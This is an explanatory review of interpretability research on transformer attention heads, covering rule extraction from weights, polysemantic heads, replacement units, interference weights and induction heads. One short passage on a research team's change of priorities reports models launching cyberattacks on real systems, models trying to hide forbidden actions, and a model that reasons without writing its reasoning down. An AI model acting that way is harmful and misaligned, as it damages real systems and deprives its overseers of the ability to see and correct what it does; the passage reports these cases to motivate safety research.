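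The programs replace only a head's QK circuit and keep its learned OV circuit, which in GPT-2 holds half of the head's weights. Their conclusion that the method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads is therefore too strong. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method for the OV circuit. It uses a head's weights to build a table that scores every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, then searches the table for known relations between them. A full description of a head would need a method like this alongside the program.

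The evidence that the programs capture even the QK circuit depends on the controls. With a simple positional pattern instead of the programs, replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads (about 35) raised its perplexity by more than 1,000%. This baseline is easy to beat because a head with the wrong attention pattern still writes to the residual stream, so it can do more harm than a head that writes nothing.

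Better evidence comes from pairing heads with many different programs. Programs that fit better raised perplexity less, with a rank correlation between IoU and the rise in perplexity stronger than 0.9 in every model. But part of that correlation may come from differences between heads, since heads that are easy to describe may also contribute little to the model's predictions.

A head that contributes almost nothing would pass a replacement test with any program. If all the vectors it can average are close to zero, it makes no difference how the program weights them. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) could set more than 12% of heads to zero, on average across 14 models, and keep accuracy on the MMLU exam within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, and the most reliable sign of an inactive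 head was a small output, whatever its attention pattern looked like.

A stricter control would replace each head's attention with its own average pattern, which depends on position but ignores the words. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, using BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's attention table over many texts and used that average for every input, then trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors to perform six language tasks. Scores fell by only 8% on average when all heads were fixed, and fixing half the heads usually caused no major loss. In RoBERTa-base, average patterns did much better than deletion on some tasks, as these scores show (1 is perfect on each scale).

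| Task | Original attention | Average patterns | All heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Classifying film reviews as positive or negative | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

A program that reproduced only a head's average pattern could therefore preserve much of a model's performance without describing how the head responds to particular words. Hayes and colleagues don't compare their programs with these average patterns, so it is unclear how much of the programs' success comes from the parts that refer to words and grammar. The results of Hassid and colleagues don't transfer directly, since their models read in both directions and the trained classifier could make up for some of the damage.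 Hassid and colleagues also found that better models lost more performance when their attention was held constant across inputs, so a modern language model might depend more on its input-specific attention.

### Reading rules off the weights

Friedman and colleagues derived their rules from the attention formula instead of guessing them from examples. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, and used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the residual stream that the heads read. Their rules state which input features make an output feature active.

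Let f_k(x_i) be the strength of input feature k at position i, d_k the direction of that feature, and u the direction used to detect the output feature. Writing each x_i as a sum of features and inserting it into the formula for a head gives two kinds of score:

value-score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attn-score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

The value score measures how much feature k promotes the output feature once the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly a position with feature q attends to a position with feature k. Leaving out constants and the part of x_i that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the activation of the output feature at position t is

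max(0, Σ_i A_ti Σ_k f_k(x_i) · value-score(k))

and the attention weight A_ti is proportional to

exp(Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_t) f_k(x_i) · attn-score(q, k))

**Skip-gram rules** come from pairs in which both scores are positive. If q is active at the current token and k was active earlier, the head attends to the earlier token, and that token promotes the output. One feature in the first layer is active on "then" in sentences such as "If you want to take the risk, then". Its top pair, "If" (value score 0.139) and "then" (attention score 0.132), accounts for most of its behaviour. Another feature in the same head is active in texts about cars. Its rule is a longer list of pairs in which "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" comes first and a word like "cruise", "seat" or "sober" comes later. The list is still easy to read because any one pair is enough to activate the feature.

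**Absence rules** arise because attention weights must sum to one. If another feature k′ attracts more attention than k but does not promote the output, its presence weakens the output or switches it off. Friedman and colleagues found a feature that is active on "com" at the end of web addresses. It depends on attention from "com" to "://", which has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. "Twitter" has a higher attention score, 0.097, and a value score of −0.007. When the address contains "twitter", the head attends to it instead and the feature's activation stays low. Because its value score is so close to zero, "twitter" hardly lowers the activation directly, and most of the suppression comes from the attention it draws away from "://". A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate this feature most would see web addresses but miss this exception.

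**Counting rules** come from the same competition when several tokens are involved. If n earlier tokens promote the output, m suppress it, and all of them receive equal attention and have equally strong effects, the sum of their effects is proportional to n − m. The feature is then active only if the promoting tokens outnumber the suppressing ones. A head can also count a single kind of token by using the first token as a reference. If each match gets as much attention as the first token and everything else gets almost none, the matches together receive 1/2 of the attention when there is one, 2/3 when there are two and 3/4 when there are three. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature whose activation tends to rise as the word "games" recurs. They isolated only a few such cases and did not estimate how common counting rules are.

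### How well the extracted rules predict

With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 features with the highest attention scores, which left 10,000 pairs. They first ranked the pairs by the product of the two scores, which depends only on the weights. They also ranked them by how much the output would change, on a small set of training texts, if a pair counted for slightly more or less.

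They tested the rules on 100 randomly chosen features per head. A rule list predicted that a feature would be active whenever the text contained any of its pairs. Recall is the share of active cases that the list predicts, and precision is the share of its predictions that are correct. Adding pairs to a list can only add positive predictions, so recall rises with length while precision may fall. The ranking that used training texts reached higher recall with fewer pairs, but its precision was somewhat lower. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well.

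Results were worse in later layers, where features needed more pairs and the predictions were still less accurate. The rules there are also harder to read, because each term stands for a feature that earlier layers have computed. An input feature in the first layer can be translated into the tokens that activate it, but translating one in a later layer would also require the rules for the layers before it. Friedman and colleagues could do this only approximately, by ignoring the MLP layers.

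Hayes and colleagues saw the opposite trend in the same model, with programs generally fitting later layers better than earlier ones. The two results are compatible because one concerns where a head attends and the other concerns what it writes. A late head's attention may be easy to predict if it has a simple default, even though what it writes depends on features that the text alone doesn't reveal.

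Skip-gram rules would be incomplete even with perfect scores, because many features also have an absence rule. To find these rules, Friedman and colleagues took each feature's strongest pair and searched for a distractor, meaning another input feature that attracts more attention and has a negative value score. They found distractors for a majority of features across the model. For the first layer, they report over a quarter in one passage and over a third in another. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor. To check that distractors have a causal effect, they inserted a distracting word at the start of texts that activated first-layer features. The activation fell, and it fell further with each copy up to the fourth.

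The main test is easier than real use would be. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues compared the texts with the highest activations against random texts with zero activation. This leaves out weak and middling activations. It also leaves out most near misses, since random texts seldom contain "If … then" or a web address with "twitter" in it. They acknowledge that the test favours recall over precision.

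Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive cases also inflates precision. Suppose a rule list catches 80% of active cases and wrongly fires on 5% of inactive ones. In a balanced test, 94% of its positive predictions would be correct, but that would fall to 14% in ordinary text if the feature were active at only 1% of positions. The researchers also set precision to 1 whenever a list made no positive predictions, which helps short lists.

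Two simplifications in the rules could also cause errors. Each rule uses one feature per token, although attention depends on the sum over all the features at both tokens. For example, "then" might attend to "if" only when the two are close, because position features can outweigh the match between the words. The search also assumes that the same feature attracts attention and promotes the output. A head that attends to the previous token and copies its meaning breaks this assumption, because it uses position to select the token but copies other features.

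### What counts as covered

Hayes and colleagues count a head as covered by a rule if a program that reads only the text can reproduce most of the head's attention table. Under a stricter standard, the model must still work when the program's table replaces the head's. By that standard, programs cover about a quarter of heads when measured by perplexity and 30–40% when measured by multiple-choice accuracy, so 60–75% of heads have no program that has been shown to be an adequate substitute. Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of heads have an IoU below 0.4, which means that even the best program puts less than 57% of the attention in the right place. The model may also be able to do without some of the covered heads, and none of the programs describe what a head writes.

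Friedman and colleagues studied output features rather than whole heads, so their result can't be converted into a share of heads. They sampled 100 of the 2,048 features in each head's dictionary and did not run the model with the rules in place of the heads. Their rules also had to do far less, predicting only whether a feature was active and not how strongly. Even so, the lists of rules are long. If every feature in every dictionary needed 100 rules, GPT-2 small would need about 29 million for its attention layers alone. Many features need fewer, and some may never be active, but the total would still be far more than anyone could read.

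## Does one head do one job?

Both surveys describe each head separately. Hayes and colleagues wrote one program per head, and Friedman and colleagues trained one dictionary of features per head. This works well if each head has a single job. If a head has three unrelated jobs, its program has to contain three programs, and if several heads share a job, no program for a single head will describe that job.

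Most claims that a head has one job are based on tests of that job. Luger and colleagues designed HeadVis to show what a head does across a broad sample of text. They used it on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, including two that earlier research had linked to a particular task.

### Newlines, years and long words

One of these heads, in an early layer, helps the model track line length when it breaks text into lines of fixed width, by attending from a newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a year or a long word to the first part ("776" to "1", or "ability" to "interpret"). Almost every strong example Luger and colleagues looked at fitted one of these descriptions.

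Different-looking tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so the apparent variety might come from a single computation. To check, Luger and colleagues took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Newlines, years and words formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. The researchers treat this as a source of hypotheses, not as proof, because the directions that vary most may not be the ones that affect attention. They propose, but have not yet run, a stricter test in which they would build three heads with one behaviour each and check whether together these reproduce the original head.

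Separating a head's jobs doesn't provide a rule for each one. For example, the year behaviour described in the first section unexpectedly stops at 1986.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

In middle layers, the tokens alone often don't explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a method for these cases, called query-key attribution. Like Friedman and colleagues, they split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the querying position and one at the position attended to. Friedman and colleagues looked for general rules, while Kamath and colleagues examine one prompt at a time, so a pair counts only if both features are active there. They also calculate how much each head contributes to a connection between a feature s at one position and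 a feature t at another in the next layer:

contribution of head h = f_s f_t · A_h · d_tᵀ W_O W_V d_s

where f_s and f_t are the strengths of the two features, d_s and d_t are their directions, and A_h is the attention weight between the two positions. The contributions show which heads matter for an answer, and the feature pairs then show why those heads attended where they did.

Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A small set of heads carried "B" to the answer. Their attention scores came mainly from the interaction between a "correct answer" feature at option B and a feature at the final position for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The constant part of the query also interacted with the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers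 even without a question. The researchers then weakened the feature at B and added it at A or C, and the changes in Haiku's answer supported this account.

Kamath and colleagues found another set of heads by asking the model whether a banana is yellow. Some of these heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they clash. The researchers had instead expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads respond to whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct, so they seem to check whether two things fit together, whatever the subject. The researchers call this conclusion preliminary because they don't know how many kinds of fit the heads can check.

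The method explains attention scores, but a head's output depends on attention weights. If there are only two tokens, one with a score of 4 gets 98% of the weight when the other scores 0, and 50% when the other also scores 4. The same feature pairs produce the first token's score in both cases. Researchers therefore have to inspect the other positions too, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to identify the ones that matter.

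### A job that nobody can state exactly

Luger and colleagues looked at one answer-selection head on ordinary text. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Such questions are rare in the data, so this is unsurprising, but the head might also have had other jobs, as the line-width head did. This time, principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud in the queries, keys and outputs.

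Query-key attribution gave a better idea of what the head does. In three examples (a multiple-choice question, a text-classification function and a dialogue between two speakers), the head matched a feature for content that the model had marked as relevant with a feature for being about to produce that content. The OV circuit then copied the content. But the three examples used entirely different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers was never active at the same time as the key feature from the classification example.

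The head could be doing one general job or many narrow jobs with a similar form. To find out, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked relevant content, in a wider range of contexts. These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them together. The same was true on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most strongly connected to a year feature were all about years.

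Luger and colleagues guess that the head has one job, which is roughly to repeat earlier content by identifying which item comes next. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to be proved wrong. "Attends to relevant content" fits almost anything a useful head might do. With a precise description, they could check every example in the dataset for exceptions.

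### Countries and foreign cities

The third head has a precise rule that covers only part of its behaviour. It is in a middle layer and attends mostly between places, people and teams. The researchers noticed that from "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

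The head's weights show how this happens. Luger and colleagues computed queries for countries and keys for cities, subtracted the average from each set, and measured the cosine similarity between them (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones, −1 for opposite ones). A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's weights act on them, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head reverses an existing association. It gives low scores to the country's own cities rather than high scores to foreign ones, and softmax then gives more weight to the city that doesn't belong.

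On ordinary text, the rule often fails to explain what the head does. Some of its strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others link places in the same region with no odd one out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 87% of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text also mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the charity's name and written features for Zambia at "a", where the later head read them.

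Attention to "a" fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital. This fits the idea that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together. But the median for the 51 other African countries was only 0.27, so a mismatch of countries can't fully explain the original 0.87. The example shows a limit of programs that read only the text, like those Claude wrote for Hayes and colleagues. To predict attention to "a", such a program would also have to reproduce what the earlier head does.

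### What rank has to do with it

A neuron in an MLP layer always writes in the same direction and can vary only the strength. If it writes (1, 1) for both years and long words, later layers cannot tell the two apart without information from other neurons. A head can write in different directions, such as (1, 0) for years and (0, 1) for long words, so a later component that reads only the first number will respond only to years. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, but that a polysemantic neuron requires superposition if later layers need to distinguish its meanings. They have not determined whether superposition plays a part in the line-width head.

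Research on neurons has since complicated this comparison. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, promotes "John" whether the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or John the Gospel writer. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by what activates it, but its output means the same thing both times, so later layers have nothing to disentangle. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers wrongly blamed superposition for the muddled neurons in a well-known image model. These results are about neurons and don't settle how jobs are divided among attention heads.

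A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it can write. In GPT-2 small, a head's OV circuit can have a rank of up to 64. Copying needs a high rank because the head has to carry many kinds of content. A rank-one OV circuit can only read one property and write one direction. The QK circuit also has a rank. Its score is a sum of products, each multiplying one property of the querying position by one property of the attended position, and a rank-one circuit has only one product.

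Kamath and colleagues give an example that needs at least two separate matches. When "Aunt Mary Sue" appears earlier in a text, Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The relevant heads match "Mary" with "token after Mary" and separately match features for the name of an aunt or uncle with each other. "Mary" barely interacts with the aunt-or-uncle feature. If a single product had computed both matches, it would also have produced strong cross-matches, for the same reason that the small models in the first section had to favour "keep … in bay".

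Even a head that does exactly one job can be hard to interpret if the job has high rank, because researchers may have to describe dozens of interacting dimensions to say what the job is. Researchers have interpreted two to six dimensions before, but Luger and colleagues don't know whether most jobs need that few or close to the full number.

### Looking for better units

If heads are the wrong units, one option is to train a replacement for the attention layer with parts that are easier to read. The simplest current method is to train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's output. The autoencoder can separate a polysemantic head's jobs if they use different output directions, and can combine contributions from several heads into one feature. But Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Attention* that this method doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. A feature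 also has no fixed link to particular heads, because their contributions vary from prompt to prompt.

Jermyn and colleagues preferred multi-token transcoders. These detect a feature at one position, move it to others with a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and write a direction there. The mixture is fixed for each feature, so it shows which heads the feature depends on. The mixture can also subtract patterns, and many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what this does for the model. The method takes the original attention patterns as given, so it can't explain them.

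Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces a layer's attention heads with many small ones, which learn new attention patterns and are trained to reproduce the layer's output. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, of which at most 64 are active at any token, and the 32 in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000. Each small head has a rank-one OV circuit. Groups of 64 or 128 small heads share a QK circuit, which keeps its full rank because reducing it made the replacement much less accurate.

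Some of the results are easy to read. On the prompt "36+62=", three small heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt: one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and another to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. When a language model rated how well short explanations fitted the heads' activity in Pythia, Lorsa did better than sparse autoencoders in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now lets visitors trace Qwen3-1.7B through Lorsa heads and a similar replacement for the MLP layers.

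All three methods give each unit a rank-one output, so they split jobs that need a higher rank. Lorsa has separate heads for induction on "ve", on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian, although the original model may use one copying operation for all of them. Multi-token transcoders produce clusters of induction features with nearly identical mixtures of heads, which suggests that these features are fragments of larger units. However, Jermyn and colleagues found no natural boundaries for those units. When they grouped the features by mixture, group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no gap between narrow jobs and broad ones.

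Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a method that could avoid this splitting. They trained a layer with many heads and penalised each head by

(‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where W_QK and W_OV are the matrices of its two circuits and ‖W‖ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to grow with rank. Suppose β is 0.75 and every singular value is 1. Ten unrelated skip-trigrams in one head cost (10 × 10)^0.75, or about 32, but only 10 in separate heads, so the penalty favours separating them. A copying head with rank 10 in both circuits also costs about 32. Splitting its output among ten heads, each of which still needs the whole QK circuit, would cost 10 × 10^0.75, or about 56, so the penalty favours keeping it together. Jermyn and colleagues saw some heads of the right kind, but the layer was hard to train and the results stayed messy. They still think the approach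 could work.

### Do heads share jobs?

Attention superposition would mean that several heads share one job while each also takes part in others. Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence for it. They compared ordinary multi-token transcoders with a version in which each feature could use only one head. The restricted version needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked unrelated tokens. Zhengfu He and colleagues found that about 25% of Lorsa's units draw on several of the original heads.

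In the later HeadVis paper, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, nevertheless say they have no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. This is a stricter requirement than a feature depending on several heads. One of Lorsa's units, which copies "you", draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5 of Pythia, but it doesn't meet the requirement because both are recognisable induction heads. Heads that duplicate each other's work would produce much of the statistical evidence without making any single head unreadable. The restricted transcoder also had less freedom to fit the data, so some loss of accuracy was likely anyway. There is good evidence that features often depend on several heads, but much weaker evidence that this is why many heads are hard to interpret.

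### Strong connections that do no good

Even with the right units, the weights between them can be misleading. Some are interference weights, which connect two readable parts of a model but are irrelevant or harmful to its predictions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say they studied one prompt at a time mainly to avoid these weights. Interference weights arise because the residual stream has too few dimensions. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 dimensions, the table of how strongly each token promotes each other token has 16.8 million entries, but it is the product of two matrices that contain 2.1 million numbers in total. Training cannot set every entry separately, so fitting the useful ones gives others arbitrary values.

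Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer model and found a clear case of interference (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it.

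To find such weights, they measured how much each one affects the model's output:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance is weighted by the model's own probabilities p, so a push towards a token with almost no probability adds very little to it. A second measure, helpfulness, is the rise in prediction error when the weight is removed. Writing out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the error by only 0.01 nats, which is a drop of about 1% in the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

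That still leaves about 99 million weights for a tiny model. In a random sample, 47.6% of all the weights helped on average, so better filtering alone won't produce a short description. An estimated 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights. Turner and colleagues suspect the model needs a different set of units, perhaps ones that group tokens by language or part of speech.

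Interference also affects the rules in the previous sections. Elhage and colleagues found skip-trigrams by looking up the largest entries in a head's tables, and Friedman and colleagues ranked some of their feature pairs by weights alone. Either list can contain strong connections that never matter on real text. Friedman and colleagues also ranked pairs by their effect on training texts, which gives some protection against this problem.

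### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced most of this work, no longer mainly aims for full decomposition. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had spent the past year moving towards research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

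Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Developers now need interpretability to investigate incidents such as cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts by models to hide forbidden actions. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable safeguard, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

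## How do two heads combine into a new operation?

In the Zambia example, a head in Claude Haiku attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had written features for Zambia there. Neither head could have produced this link alone. The best-understood result of this kind of composition is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

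### Three places to read an earlier head's output

A head multiplies the residual stream by its query, key and value matrices, so an earlier head's output can affect it through any of the three. In Q-composition, the earlier output changes the query at a position, which affects where the later head attends from that position. In K-composition, it changes the key at a position, which affects how much attention that position receives. In V-composition, it changes the value, which affects what the later head copies from the positions it attends to.

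Elhage and colleagues measured all three from the weights. Let OV₁ be the earlier head's output-value matrix, and QK₂ and OV₂ the matrices of the later head's two circuits. Then

Q-composition = ‖QK₂ᵀ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ · ‖OV₁‖)

K-composition = ‖QK₂ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ · ‖OV₁‖)

V-composition = ‖OV₂ OV₁‖ / (‖OV₂‖ · ‖OV₁‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. Each ratio is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions the earlier head writes, and it can't exceed 1. Unrelated matrices overlap a little by chance, so the researchers subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. A high ratio shows that one head can read another's output, but not that this matters on real text.

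V-composition is the least powerful of the three. If the attention patterns are fixed, two heads that compose through values act like one "virtual" head, whose pattern is the product of their patterns and whose OV matrix is OV₂OV₁. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers can carry information two positions forward. Elhage and colleagues froze the patterns of a two-layer model without MLP layers and removed only the contributions that passed through two heads by V-composition, which hardly worsened the model's predictions. Q- and K-composition change the patterns, so a virtual head cannot replace them.

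The main composition in that model was K-composition with a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues first reported almost no other kind, but later found that a software bug had distorted their diagram. The corrected diagram shows two of the induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### What one layer cannot do

Copying whatever followed the earlier "a" gives "t" for the sequence "a t c b a" and "b" for "a b c t a". Both sequences contain the same tokens and end with the same token, so a first-layer head whose scores depend only on tokens produces exactly the same output for both.

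Information about position doesn't solve this, because repeats occur at all distances and a head can't find them all by attending a fixed distance back. The head needs information about which token came just before each earlier position, but in the first layer the key at a position contains only that position's own token and its place in the text. The "t" in "a t" therefore has the same key as a "t" at the same position that follows a different token.

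One-layer models use skip-trigrams. A rule such as "t … a → t" raises the probability of "t" after "a" whenever "t" has occurred earlier, whether or not that earlier "t" followed "a". Such rules work only for token combinations the model learned in training.

### An induction head, step by step

Given the sequence "c a t c a", the model should predict "t". Suppose the residual stream at each position has nine numbers, in three blocks of three, for the current token, the previous token and the prediction. In each block, the numbers stand for "c", "a" and "t", in that order. At the start, only the current-token block is filled.

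The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. Its OV circuit copies the earlier position's current-token block into the later position's previous-token block.

| Position | Token | Current-token block | Previous-token block | Score from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | a | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | t | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 5 |
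| 4 | c | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 5 | a | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

(Position 1 has no predecessor, so the head can attend only to position 1 itself and writes "c" there. A start marker would avoid this.)

The induction head in the next layer makes its query from the current-token block and its key from the previous-token block. At position 5 the query is (0, 1, 0), which we can multiply by 5 to sharpen the match. Its dot product with each key gives the scores in the last column. Only position 3 scores above zero, because it is the only position where the previous token was "a".

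Softmax turns a score of 5 into e⁵, or 148.4, and each score of 0 into 1. Position 3 gets 148.4/152.4 = 0.974 of the attention, and the other four get about 0.007 each. The OV circuit then copies the current-token blocks, weighted by attention, into the prediction block at position 5. The result is (0.013, 0.013, 0.974), a strong push towards "t".

Before any correction for chance, the K-composition in this example is √3/(√3 · √3), or 0.58, because QK₂, OV₁ and their product each contain three ones and otherwise zeros. Q-composition and V-composition are both 0 because the induction head doesn't use the previous-token block in its queries or values.

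If "a" has had several continuations, the head averages them. After "c a t c a r c a t c a", about two thirds of its output would favor "t" and one third "r". The head therefore estimates how often each token follows "a" from the text so far. Longer texts need a higher matching score to keep attention on the matches, though. With a score of 5 and a single match among 1,000 positions, position 3 would get only 13% of the attention.

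These steps don't depend on which tokens "c", "a" and "t" are. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The heads' weights were also consistent with these steps. Both the matching part of the QK circuit and the OV circuit had mostly positive eigenvalues, as matching and copying the same token require. The researchers had picked the heads for their strong K-composition, but strong composition doesn't have to be positive, so the selection didn't guarantee this result.

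*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence that GPT-2 can reach the same result through Q-composition. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and brings back their position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's logit.

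### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

In-context learning means using earlier parts of the input to predict later parts better, without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, measured here in nats.

They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the 500th token gets about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the jump was visible as a bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models didn't form induction heads or show the jump.

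The models' errors also changed. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared a few times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This is only a correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

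new key at j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_{j−1}

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer the information about the previous token that it otherwise lacks. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

The most direct evidence came from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but their share of the total is harder to determine there because heads and MLP layers interact. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They graded their strongest evidence as follows.

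| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They provide some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They provide most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In large models, training may instead reach a point where heads begin to compose in general, and induction heads are just one of several mechanisms that appear then. The stable gap of 0.4 nats after the jump doesn't rule this out, because prediction at the 50th token keeps improving, and maintaining the same gap at later tokens may require additional mechanisms.

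Later experiments added causal evidence on narrow tasks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a model had to give one of two labels shown in its input. It guessed between them until induction heads formed, then reached 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so by then those heads contributed almost entirely through composition.

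*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These results show that larger models need induction heads for such sequences, but there are many other ways to use context in ordinary text.

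### Matching by sound and meaning

An induction head is more useful if it can match related tokens as well as identical ones. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test but also matched by meaning. One linked corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. The researchers chose these examples by hand and could not explain the mechanism.

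Luger and colleagues traced a similar case in Haiku. In a rhyming text, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared before, so this couldn't be literal induction. The strongest pair in the query-key attribution was a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

In terms of the table above, the previous-token block at the line break holds the sound of "dream" instead of the token, and the query at "gleam" holds a matching sound. Only the QK circuit's matching is approximate. The OV circuit works exactly as in literal induction, reading "the current token is a line break" and writing "predict a line break". The head therefore predicts that the line ends after "gleam", as it did after "dream", but doesn't supply the rhyming word.

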